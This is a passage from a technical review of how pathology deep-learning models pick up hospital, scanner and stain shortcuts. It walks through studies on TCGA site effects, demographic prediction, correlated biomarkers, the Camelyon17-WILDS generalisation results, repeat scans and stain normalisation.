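Keeping hospitals whole lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. With the ordinary split, networks had predicted 56 of the characteristics better than chance. Of these, 51 had a lower AUC with the new split, and 20 were no longer predictable. Some of the larger changes were:

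| Characteristic | Cancer | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *PIK3R1* mutation | Squamous lung | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| No progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
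| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

A lower AUC could mean that the network had used the hospital as a shortcut, or only that it performs worse on unfamiliar slides. With the new split, networks still predicted hormone-receptor status and distinguished the two main types of breast cancer almost as well as before. Those tests also used slides from unfamiliar hospitals, so unfamiliar staining alone probably doesn't explain why predictions of ancestry fell to chance. It could still have contributed, because differences in staining disrupt a faint signal more easily than a strong one.

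Some of the other declines may be noise. An AUC of 0.386 means the network usually ranked a patient with the mutation below one without it. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mutations were rare, which makes the scores unstable. They also note that the new split can hide a real biological association if it exists at only one hospital.

None of the 58 tasks was to distinguish cancer from benign tissue. The closest were predicting tumour type and grade, where performance remained good, so this audit is not evidence that a cancer detector must depend on the hospital. The risk is greater in a collection where cancer and benign slides come from different places. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcome varies between hospitals, which would reveal such a collection before anyone trained a network on it.

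### Ancestry, race and the hospital

The breast cancer result suggests that networks inferred ancestry mainly by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues tested this further on 20 patients from the University of Chicago, 17 of African and three of European ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split were more likely to predict African ancestry falsely than networks trained with a split that kept each hospital's patients together. This would be expected if the ordinary split had let networks learn to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. But only the three patients of European ancestry could produce such an error, and the significance test treated their patches as independent.

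Howard and colleagues suggested studying demographic characteristics in slides stained and scanned at a single centre. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai, a New York health system with centralised staining and scanning. They used a foundation model to convert patches of the slides into lists of numbers, then used multiple-instance learning to predict each patient's sex, age group and self-reported race.

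The average AUC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. For sex alone, the AUC ranged from 0.594 for the pancreas to 0.970 for the stomach. The age results may be too high because the researchers split the data by case instead of by patient, but the effect is probably small, since at least 72% of the patients had only one case.

Differences in disease could explain some of this. For example, younger women have more fibroadenomas (benign breast lumps), so a network that recognised a fibroadenoma could predict that the patient was young. To test this, Chen and colleagues calculated the AUC within groups of cases with similar written diagnoses. It fell by only about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. However, the groups were broad, with only ten for all the breast cases, so disease could still vary considerably within each one.

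Chen and colleagues predicted race from breast tissue with an AUC of 0.750, while Howard and colleagues' networks predicted ancestry no better than chance when no hospital contributed to both the training and test data. These findings may be compatible. Chen and colleagues' Mount Sinai study had more than 29,000 breast cases with a recorded race, compared with 905 breast cancer patients in Howard and colleagues' TCGA test, so it could probably detect a much fainter signal. It also used a different kind of network and self-reported race instead of genetic ancestry.

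Centralised staining doesn't remove every non-biological difference between patients. Pigment is an obvious possible explanation for why race was easiest to predict in skin, but Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups, which would change the mix of slides from each group.

### Molecular markers that occur together

Keeping each hospital's data in one fold does not separate characteristics that occur together within a tumour. In Howard and colleagues' colorectal data, networks could still predict *BRAF* mutations and microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Colorectal tumours with high MSI often also have a *BRAF* mutation, so a network might predict one by recognising the other.

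In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Their networks predicted molecular markers in tumours already diagnosed as cancer. Confusing two markers could lead to the wrong treatment, because high MSI suggests immunotherapy may work, while a *BRAF* mutation calls for drugs that target the mutated protein.

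A test stratified by MSI status can reveal whether a network detects only MSI rather than the *BRAF* mutation itself. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have high MSI, and 80 of these have a *BRAF* mutation. Of the other 800, 40 have the mutation. A network that detects only MSI would flag 80 of the 120 patients with the mutation (66.7%) and clear 760 of the 880 without it (86.4%). For a network with only two possible outputs, the AUC is the average of these two rates, or 0.77. Within each MSI group, however, the network gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

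Dawood and colleagues found substantial drops of this kind for *BRAF* within groups defined by MSI, and vice versa. They combined these comparisons with permutation tests, which shuffle labels to estimate the effect of chance.

Tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a cancer looks, had a similar effect. Among 717 White patients with breast cancer, a network predicted oestrogen-receptor status with an AUC of 0.85, but only 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours. According to *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick's press release about the study, networks had an accuracy of just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. The study mainly reports AUC, however, and if these figures are AUCs, grade alone accounts for roughly five-sixths of the networks' improvement over chance.

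Relying on such associations becomes a problem when they change. Among endometrial cancers, *TP53* mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in high-grade tumours in a second collection. A network trained on TCGA had an AUC of 0.70 among TCGA's high-grade tumours and 0.36 among those in the second collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the decline to the changed association with grade. But all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, so that can't be the whole explanation unless the network also picked up differences within the high-grade category. Differences in slide preparation between the two collections may have contributed.

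In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature Biomedical Engineering, one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the study, which originally included CLAM and a network that represents a slide as a graph. Dawood and colleagues added tests with TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on about 330,000 slides, and found the same pattern. When they used it to predict *TP53* mutations in endometrial cancer, the AUC fell from 0.83 for all tumours to 0.77 for high-grade ones. For a version that predicted several markers at once, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77.

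Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. The researchers replied that breast cancer patients with and without each marker were similar in age and sex and differed at most moderately in race. They repeated the analysis in White patients only, which produced the oestrogen-receptor figures above. They did not report a similar check for the submitting hospital, but they recommended that future studies include one.

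The same reviewer asked for a model that took the associations into account. Dawood and colleagues declined, saying that their aim was to evaluate existing methods. The first reviewer also asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a direct laboratory test is available. The researchers agreed that these networks should not replace such tests, and proposed using the networks to decide which patients to test first. Only the third reviewer, who had already called the paper excellent, assessed the revised version before the journal accepted it, so the file doesn't show whether the other two found the replies convincing.

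The comparisons within a grade have two further weaknesses. First, for some of them, the researchers trained a separate model for each grade, and the AUC for *TP53* mutations in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Each model had fewer patients to learn from, which would lower its score even without a shortcut. Second, a mutation may itself affect a tumour's grade. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* describes the study's ideal model as one that predicts a marker only from that marker's biological effects. If a *TP53* mutation makes nuclei look more abnormal, that abnormality is one of those effects, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the evidence an ideal model would use.

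The study is relevant to cancer detection only by analogy. The shortcuts it describes are largely biological correlates of the marker and have little to do with stain or scanner. A mutation may also leave no visible trace of its own, whereas pathologists diagnose cancer from structures they can see, so a cancer detector has direct evidence to use. The detector might still rely on something that often accompanies cancer, such as inflammation, and miss tumours without it. Researchers could check for this in the same way, by testing the detector separately on slides with and without inflammation.

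### Differences in error between patient groups

Hospital signatures and correlated disease features can both make a network less accurate for some patients than for others. In 2024, Vaidya and colleagues studied these differences in networks that identified subtypes of breast and lung cancer and predicted a mutation in brain tumours. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that performance varied with race, insurance and age, and that foundation models reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

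A team led by Harvard Medical School published a broader comparison in December 2025, covering four pathology models and 20 cancer types. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, though this figure does not measure how large the differences were. The models confused subtypes of lung cancer more often when the patient was African American or male, and subtypes of breast cancer more often when the patient was young. Some of the differences were in detecting cancer, including breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancer, so this study is more directly relevant to cancer detection than the work on molecular markers.

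The Harvard team proposed three causes:

- Some groups supplied fewer training slides. This can't be the only cause, because some differences remained when the groups were of similar size.
- Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models become better at diagnosing them in those groups.
- Tumours differ genetically between groups. A model that uses the visible effects of a common mutation to recognise a cancer will do worse in groups where that mutation is rarer.

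Howard and colleagues' audit suggests another possible cause of apparent differences between patient groups. If most patients from one group come from a few hospitals, the difference may partly reflect how those hospitals prepare their slides. To separate the effect of the hospital from that of the group, researchers would need to compare patients from different groups at the same hospital.

Kun-Hsing Yu, the Harvard study's senior author, says that the models infer demographic information from slides and rely on it when making a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that neither a network's ability to predict race nor a difference in error rates between groups proves that a diagnostic model uses race. For example, if one group has more tumours of a type that is hard to classify, a model will make more errors in that group even if it uses no demographic information.

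The Harvard team developed a training method called FAIR-Path to reduce these disparities. It uses contrastive learning to make a model emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that this reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one.

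A gap between two groups can also narrow because the model becomes less accurate for the group with the better results, so the percentage is hard to interpret without each group's accuracy before and after the change. The improvement may also depend on which hospitals supplied the slides. If a model had associated a demographic group with a particular hospital's stain, FAIR-Path might weaken that association in the training data without making the model more accurate on another hospital's slides. Repeating the comparison with all of each hospital's slides in a single fold would test this.

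## Tests on hospitals left out of training

The most direct way to check whether a cancer detector works at a new hospital is to train it on images from some hospitals and test it on images from another. Researchers have often done this with Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of lymph-node image patches from five Dutch hospitals. Standard CNNs have lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy at one of them, where separately trained copies of the same network have also scored very differently. CNNs have performed much better in some external tests on other data.

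### The Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets to measure how well models perform on data from new sources. For the cancer dataset, they took 50 slides from the CAMELYON17 collection, ten from each of five hospitals, on which pathologists had outlined the tumour. They cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels, each about 0.1 mm across, and labelled a patch as tumour if its central 32 × 32 pixels contained any tumour.

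| Part | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | Ten slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| Test | Ten slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Half the patches in each part contain tumour, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. The test results are therefore closer to a bad case than to what would be expected at a typical new hospital.

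The ID validation score is too high, for a different reason. Its patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their pixels. Only about a tenth of the patches from these slides are in the validation set, so most validation patches probably have a neighbour in the training set. Some of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from that overlap rather than the change of hospital.

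Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet121 from random starting weights ten times, each with a different seed. They also tried three methods that use the hospital labels during training. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's final features. Group DRO focuses training on the hospital with the highest loss. The third method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), developed by Arjovsky and colleagues.

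| Training method | ID validation | OOD validation | Test hospital | Standard deviation at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

None of the three methods improved on ordinary training at the test hospital. With ten runs per method, each average has a standard error of 2.0 to 2.6 points, so CORAL was clearly worse and IRM probably worse, while the small deficit for Group DRO could be due to chance. Three training hospitals may be too few for methods designed to learn what hospitals have in common.

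Those results date from 2020, but ordinary training still produces similar failures. In September 2026, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues reported in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* that a DenseNet121 was 96.6% accurate at the training hospitals, 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at another. They wanted a network whose errors they could correct statistically, so they had no reason to maximize its accuracy.

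The network's average output at the two unseen hospitals was 0.339, although half the patches contained tumour, so it tended to miss cancer. If it had labelled 33.9% of patches as tumour, it would have detected a little over half of the tumour patches and correctly labelled almost nine in ten of the normal ones.

According to Teney and colleagues, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task had already exceeded the best in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in their experiments. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) introduced a training method that, with a small CNN, outperformed the alternatives it was compared with on held-out hospitals.

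Recent results are hard to rank because researchers now divide the five hospitals in different ways. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) trains networks from scratch on three hospitals and tests them on the other two. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of eight pathology foundation models, uses one hospital for training and another for testing, in all 20 possible pairings. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) groups the three hospitals that share a scanner model and treats the other two, each with its own scanner model, as unfamiliar. Both the scanner and the laboratory are new at those two hospitals, so either could cause a drop in accuracy.

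All of these tests also use tissue from one organ, one country and one research collection, so a network that passed them could still fail on lymph nodes from elsewhere.

### Networks that tie at the training hospitals

Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of model on Camelyon17-WILDS and compared their accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals with their accuracy at the test hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% at the test hospital.

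Koh and colleagues found the same thing within a single architecture. When they used the ID validation set to choose the settings, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.1 points for ID accuracy but 4.9 points for accuracy at the test hospital. This is an example, on cancer images, of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The variation between seeds also makes single results easy to misread. For the ordinary networks in the table above, a team that ran ten seeds and reported only the best could expect a score of about 80% instead of 70%. Koh and colleagues therefore ask anyone who submits a result to do ten runs.

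Miller and colleagues then looked for the source of the variation. They measured how closely ID accuracy tracked accuracy at the test hospital, using R², under several training conditions:

| Training condition | R², single runs | R², averages of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, full training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped at the best OOD validation score | Not given | 0.46 |
| Stopped at the best ID validation score | Not given | 0.77 |
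| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over random seeds made almost no difference under ordinary training, so random variation between runs can't explain why some architectures did much better than others. Pretraining on everyday photographs also didn't make in-distribution accuracy a better predictor of accuracy on the left-out hospitals.

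Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals. This considerably raised average accuracy at the test hospital and made ID accuracy a much better predictor of accuracy there, probably because a network gains little from exact colour once colour varies at random, so it has to learn features that carry over between hospitals. However, all the networks trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, and the relationship might be weaker among networks with lower ID accuracy.

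Some of the variation may come from the test set. Chance would move a score by only about 0.16 points if the 85,054 patches were independent, but they come from ten slides, and *PRISM* reports that tumour patches are concentrated in two or three slides per hospital. A network's success in finding cancer at the test hospital may therefore depend mostly on two or three tumours.

To test how much such repetition matters, Miller and colleagues used photographs of aeroplanes and cats, building test sets from many altered copies of a few images. The R² between familiar and new data was 0.66 with very few distinct images, compared with 0.94 with many. Repetition in the training images had much less effect. A larger set of slides from the fifth hospital might therefore bring the networks' scores closer together, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from a simulation with everyday photographs.

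Teney and colleagues found that training can push the two accuracies in opposite directions. They took the ten DenseNet121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds and froze everything except the last layer. They then retrained that layer from scratch with ten new seeds, saving the result after each of ten passes through the data:

10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 passes = 1,000 models

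For nearly all ten networks, further passes through the training data slightly increased in-distribution accuracy and reduced accuracy at the test hospital. Since the earlier layers never changed, both kinds of model had the same features available. Further training only changed how the features were weighted, and it increased the weight of those that were less useful at the test hospital.

The changes in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two layers responded to the same features. These models covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. Accuracy at the test hospital first rose along with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy approached its maximum. The pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others, and few developers would train a last layer this way. Still, the result shows that a network with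 slightly lower ID accuracy can be the better choice for another hospital.

This is compatible with the positive relationship that Miller and colleagues found when they stopped training at the best ID score, because Miller's group compared different architectures, whereas Teney and colleagues compared versions of one network. A good architecture can do better everywhere even if training it for longer makes it worse at new hospitals. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models from the tenth pass, with all ten networks on the same graph, the downward trend disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracy and very different results at the test hospital.

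### Choosing a network by its score at another hospital

If ID validation can't separate these networks, the obvious remedy is to choose between them using slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches:

| Validation images used to choose | ID accuracy | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the training hospitals | 98.7% | 65.8% |
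| From the fourth hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

Using the fourth hospital for validation raised accuracy by 4.5 points at the test hospital but lowered it by 5.5 points at the training hospitals. The gain is a little under two standard errors, so it is promising but not conclusive. On the five other WILDS datasets where Koh and colleagues made this comparison, the choice of validation set made little or no difference.

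Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on a different group of datasets, where selecting models by in-distribution (ID) validation gave better results. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because those datasets have fewer sources, some of which differ as much as cartoons and photographs. A validation source helps only if it differs from the training data in roughly the same way as the hospital where the model will be used.

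The earlier example with two cues shows why. If colour is unrelated to the diagnosis at the validation hospital, the developer will correctly choose the tissue network. But if that hospital has the same scanner as the training hospitals and similar staining habits, and colour predicts the diagnosis correctly 92% of the time there, the colour network will score higher than the tissue network, which is 90% accurate. The colour network's accuracy will still fall to 50% at a hospital where colour is unrelated to the diagnosis.

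CORAL and IRM both averaged 86.2% at the fourth hospital, ahead of ordinary training at 84.9%. A developer who picked a training method by that score would have chosen one of these two, and would have scored 6 to 11 points lower at the fifth hospital than with ordinary training. Koh and colleagues concluded that some networks do well at both the training and the test hospitals, but that the training and validation data are not enough to identify them reliably.

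Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the score at the validation hospital, which supplied only ten slides. This may partly explain why the ordinary networks did so much better at the fourth hospital than at the fifth.

A more reliable method is to leave out each hospital in turn and choose the training procedure with the best average score, or the best score at its worst hospital. Even with five hospitals, the average would be quite uncertain. If a procedure's accuracy varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points, its average would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. Comparing two procedures at the same hospitals would remove some of this uncertainty. The developer would still need slides from a sixth hospital for the final test, because all five would have influenced the choice.

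### External tests on other cancers

Koh and colleagues describe testing at a different hospital as the gold standard for medical models. They accept testing on a different scanner at the same hospital as a minimum, and cite Campanella and colleagues as an example. But how much an external test reveals depends on what else changes with the hospital.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN* (August 2026), Paun, Taciuc and colleagues trained an EfficientNetB0 on three public collections to recognise squamous cell carcinoma of the mouth and throat. They then tested it on 20,000 lymph-node patches from PatchCamelyon, so both the tissue and the data source differed from those used in training.

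| Measure | Mouth and throat images | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 56.9% |
| Sensitivity | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.9% | 62.0% |

On the lymph nodes, the network was less accurate than a program that called every patch normal, which would have been right for 58.9% of patches. Paun and colleagues emphasise that the network detected most of the metastatic tissue, but it labelled 77% of all patches as cancer, and random labelling at that rate would have found 77% of the metastases. The balanced accuracy of 62% is a fairer summary and indicates that only a little of what the network had learned was useful on lymph nodes.

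The score on mouth and throat images is probably too high. One of the three collections is the set of 1,224 images in which Hua and Zhou found identical pictures in both classes. Paun and colleagues used a version expanded to 5,128 images with altered copies, then split the merged data at random. Copies of the same original could therefore appear in both the training and test sets.

Differences other than scanner and stain could also explain the drop. Lymph nodes are full of small immune cells with dark, closely packed nuclei, which a network trained on mouth tissue could easily mistake for a tumour. The metastases came from breast cancer, which looks different from squamous cell carcinoma. The researchers shrank some of the training photographs from 2,592 pixels wide to 96, so cells would not appear at the same size as in the lymph-node patches. They also trained only new final layers, leaving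 the network's ImageNet features unchanged.

In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had much better results with a network that outlines the tumour on a slide (segmentation). They developed it with 20,270 whole-slide images from 4,305 patients with colorectal, endometrial, lung or prostate cancer. They fixed their main analysis in advance and tested the network on separate groups totalling 3,068 patients, who had one of those four cancers or breast or bladder cancer.

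They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that both outlines share divided by the sum of the two areas. If a pathologist marks 10 mm² as tumour, the network marks 12 mm², and 9 mm² of this overlaps, the result is:

Dice = (2 × 9) / (10 + 12) = 82%

The average was above 80% in every external group of tumours that surgeons had removed in one piece, including two with breast cancer, which was not in the training data. It was also above 83% in all four TCGA groups tested. When the researchers scanned one set of colorectal slides on five scanners, the average ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6%. At least three of those scanners had not been used for the training images.

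A Dice coefficient of 84% may be close to the practical limit. On one set of breast slides, the average Dice between two pathologists' outlines was only 77%, while the Dice between the network's outlines and those of one of the pathologists was 88%. The network lost some accuracy on new patients, since it scored five to seven points higher on the colorectal and lung slides used in development.

The network failed mainly on small fragments of early bladder tumours, which surgeons remove through the urethra. It marked no tumour on 108 of 332 such slides, although all of them contained tumour. It worked well on most of the others, with an average Dice of 87% where its outline overlapped the tumour. Skrede and colleagues think the network did respond to many of the missed tumours, but so weakly that the final processing step, which removes faint regions, discarded the response.

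### What separates the successes from the failures

The most obvious difference is the amount and variety of training data. Koh and colleagues trained their networks on 30 slides, compared with more than 20,000 images for the segmentation network. Skrede and colleagues also used two scanners for their training slides, which made one scanner's colours less useful as a cue.

More data also seems to have made the results more repeatable. Skrede and colleagues trained two further copies of their network with different seeds. In nearly every external group, the copies' average Dice differed from the original's by less than half a percentage point, and the largest difference outside the fragmented bladder samples was 1.3 points. By comparison, results on Camelyon17-WILDS had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds. The measures are different, but the gap is too large for that to explain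 all of it.

Varied training data helps mainly when it covers the kinds of differences that will appear in new slides. Skrede and colleagues also trained four specialised networks, each on a single type of cancer. These networks did about as well as the general network on new patients with the same cancer but mostly failed on other cancers, although the lung network worked well on endometrial tumours. The mouth-cancer network's poor result on lymph nodes is therefore unsurprising, and it might have happened even with far more training slides from the mouth.

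The shortcuts a network can use also depend on its task. A site signature covers a whole slide, so it can help a network label slides but can't help a segmentation network locate the tumour. Good segmentation results at new hospitals are therefore only partial evidence that slide-level diagnosis will be as reliable there. Skrede and colleagues' external groups consisted of cancer patients, so they provide little evidence of how often the network would raise a false alarm in someone without cancer.

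Altering colours during training adds variety more cheaply than collecting slides from more hospitals. Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence here that it helps, because they changed the training colours but kept the hospitals the same. Altering colours can't prepare a network for a new organ or for tumours that come in fragments.

### Why a drop in accuracy does not prove a shortcut

A network can do worse at a new hospital because the hospital's cases are harder. For example, the segmentation network marked nothing on 38% of bladder slides with the earliest tumours, which had not grown into the layer beneath the bladder lining, compared with 13% of slides with tumours that had. In TCGA's bladder slides, it found no tumour on 2% of those with intact tissue and 14% of those with fragments. A hospital that treats more early bladder cancer would have more failures even if its staining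 and scanner matched those used in training.

The labels can differ too. Wu, Nearchou and colleagues trained DenseNet classifiers in Edinburgh to predict whether breast tumours carry each of three receptors that guide treatment, then tested them on patients in Japan (*Breast Cancer Hormone Receptor Status Determination from H&E-Stained Biopsy Images*, 2026). The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 for oestrogen receptors, from 0.80 to 0.75 for progesterone receptors, and from 0.75 to 0.50 for HER2.

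The Edinburgh and Japanese hospitals differed in their scanners and laboratories, but also in their mix of tumour types and the antibodies they used to determine the correct answer. A pathologist reviewed the misclassified Japanese cases and found no consistent feature that explained the errors, which makes a simple explanation such as too little tumour on the slide less likely. The review did not compare these cases with the Edinburgh ones, so the two groups of patients may still have differed in how difficult their cases were to classify.

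Koh and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on the same test slides with and without training data from the test hospital, because if the slides are intrinsically hard, a network trained on similar ones should also struggle. When they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Training on a single slide, with about 6% of the test patches, therefore closed about half of the gap to the ID score. Much of the original drop must have come from something the network could learn from that slide, so difficulty can't be the only cause. The remaining gap could mean that the other nine slides are harder, that one slide is too little to learn from, or that overlap between patches inflated the ID score.

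The experiment doesn't show that the original networks used a shortcut, because one extra slide would also help if the test hospital's stain was simply unfamiliar.

*PRISM* makes it easier to separate the two, because each model learns from only one hospital and half the patches from that hospital contain tumour. The hospital's overall signature is the same for both classes, so it can't have served as a shortcut. Even so, calibration at a new hospital (how well predicted probabilities match the actual share of tumours) varied, mostly depending on which hospital supplied the test patches. This suggests that the test hospital's slides cause much of the problem, either because they look unusual or because their few tumours are unusual.

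Even within one hospital, a network could use the shade of individual slides as a shortcut. Suppose three of ten slides supply 90% of the tumour patches, while the normal patches come equally from all ten. A network that recognised those three slides and called all their patches tumour and all others normal would be right on 90% of the tumour patches and 70% of the normal ones, or 80% overall if there were equal numbers of each. It would do equally well on validation patches from the same slides. Koh and colleagues mention that slides with less tumour supply fewer patches in total, so the normal patches are probably less evenly spread than in this example and the shortcut is probably weaker.

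A test at another hospital can't show whether appearance alone causes a drop in performance, because the patients and their tissue also change. Researchers need to keep those the same and change only the stain or the scanner, for example by scanning the same slides on two scanners.

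## Repeat scans of the same tissue and attempts to correct for stain and scanner

Scanning one glass slide on two scanners is the clearest test of whether the scanner affects a network's prediction. Both images show the same cells with the same stain, so any change in the prediction must come from the scanner or the software that processed the file. The effect of staining is harder to isolate. A laboratory can cut neighbouring slices from one block of tissue and stain each differently, but the slices don't contain exactly the same cells, so a small change in the prediction may correctly reflect a difference in the tissue.

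Paired scans can also show that a network's results for individual patients depend on the scanner, even when its overall accuracy does not. Suppose a network classifies one slide from each of 100 patients as cancer or not cancer, and gets ten wrong with each scanner, with no overlap between the two sets of errors. Its accuracy is 90% with both scanners, but 20 patients would get a different result depending on which one was used.

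A change in the network's answer between scans of the same tissue doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut, and neither does a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. An unchanged answer can still be wrong. For example, a program that calls every slide benign would give the same answer on every scan, including scans of cancer.

### Networks tested on more than one scanner

Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested networks that find dividing cells in images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. The average F1 was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. Each scanner had imaged different tumours, however, so differences between the tumours could explain some of the drop.

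In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by scanning each of 48 slides on five scanners. They took ten square regions from every slide, each 0.8 mm wide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images. When they plotted ResNet50 features for all the images together, images from different scanners overlapped heavily because variation between tissues hid the variation between scanners. When they instead measured how far each image differed from the same region on a reference scanner, the scanners separated clearly.

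They then trained a CNN to mark cancer, the supporting tissue around it and background, using other slides from two of the five scanners. To measure consistency, they calculated the Dice coefficient between the network's own outlines of a region on two different scanners. Five scanners make ten pairs, and they reported the average and the worst. They also measured accuracy against human outlines on a separate set of test images:

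| Training method | Average agreement between scanners | Agreement for the worst pair | Accuracy (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 84.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Random brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 86.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Random stain changes | 88.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Style borrowed from other training images | 88.1% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Borrowed style plus a consistency penalty | 90.3% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

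If two outlines have the same area, a Dice of 75.6% means that about a quarter of each lies outside the other. Small errors in aligning two scans also lower the agreement, so the network may not account for all of the mismatch. SCORPION has no repeat scans from the same machine that could be used to measure the effect of alignment.

The tumour segmentation network that Skrede and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 images seems steadier. Its average Dice score against the pathologists' outlines differed between two scanners by less than 0.6 percentage points for colorectal, endometrial and lung tumours, and by less than 1.4 points for breast tumours. These figures compare average accuracy, so gains on some slides could cancel losses on others.

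A much larger drop appears in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (2026), by Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues. They used breast cancer images that exist in two versions, one from an Aperio scanner and one from a Hamamatsu scanner. The task was to grade how abnormal the nuclei looked. They trained networks on Aperio images only and tested them on both versions of the same 120 regions. The F1 scores of a VGG19 trained in colour were:

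| Abnormality of nuclei | Aperio | Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.30 |

VGG19's average F1 fell from 0.53 on the Aperio images to 0.30 on the Hamamatsu images. A program that always answered "moderate" would score 0.22, so the network had lost most of its advantage over a constant answer. A colour ResNet50 scored 0.40 on the Aperio images and also 0.30 on the Hamamatsu images, so choosing VGG19 for its higher score on the familiar scanner would have brought no benefit on the other one.

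These networks were unusually fragile. Srisermphoak and colleagues had only 297 training images before adding flipped copies, and they left out random colour changes to see the networks' natural sensitivity. The result for severe abnormality depends on just 22 test images.

### Stain normalisation

To match an image to a reference slide, many stain normalisation methods start from the way dyes absorb light. Each extra layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the remaining light, so brightness does not fall in a straight line as dye increases. Software therefore converts brightness into optical density, which does rise in proportion to the amount of dye:

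OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is a pixel's brightness in one colour channel and I₀ is the brightness of blank glass. Because two dyes produce the colour, the optical densities of the three channels are a sum of two parts:

OD = h × H + e × E

H and E are each a set of three numbers for how strongly haematoxylin and eosin absorb red, green and blue light, and h and e are the amounts of the two dyes in the pixel.

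A widely used method that Macenko and colleagues published in 2009 works in four steps:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard the nearly blank ones.
2. Find the flat plane that best fits the remaining values, and take two directions near its extremes as H and E.
3. Solve for h and e at each pixel, then rescale them so that the strongest staining matches the reference.
4. Rebuild the image with the reference slide's H and E:

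I_new = I₀ × 10^−(h_new × H_ref + e_new × E_ref)

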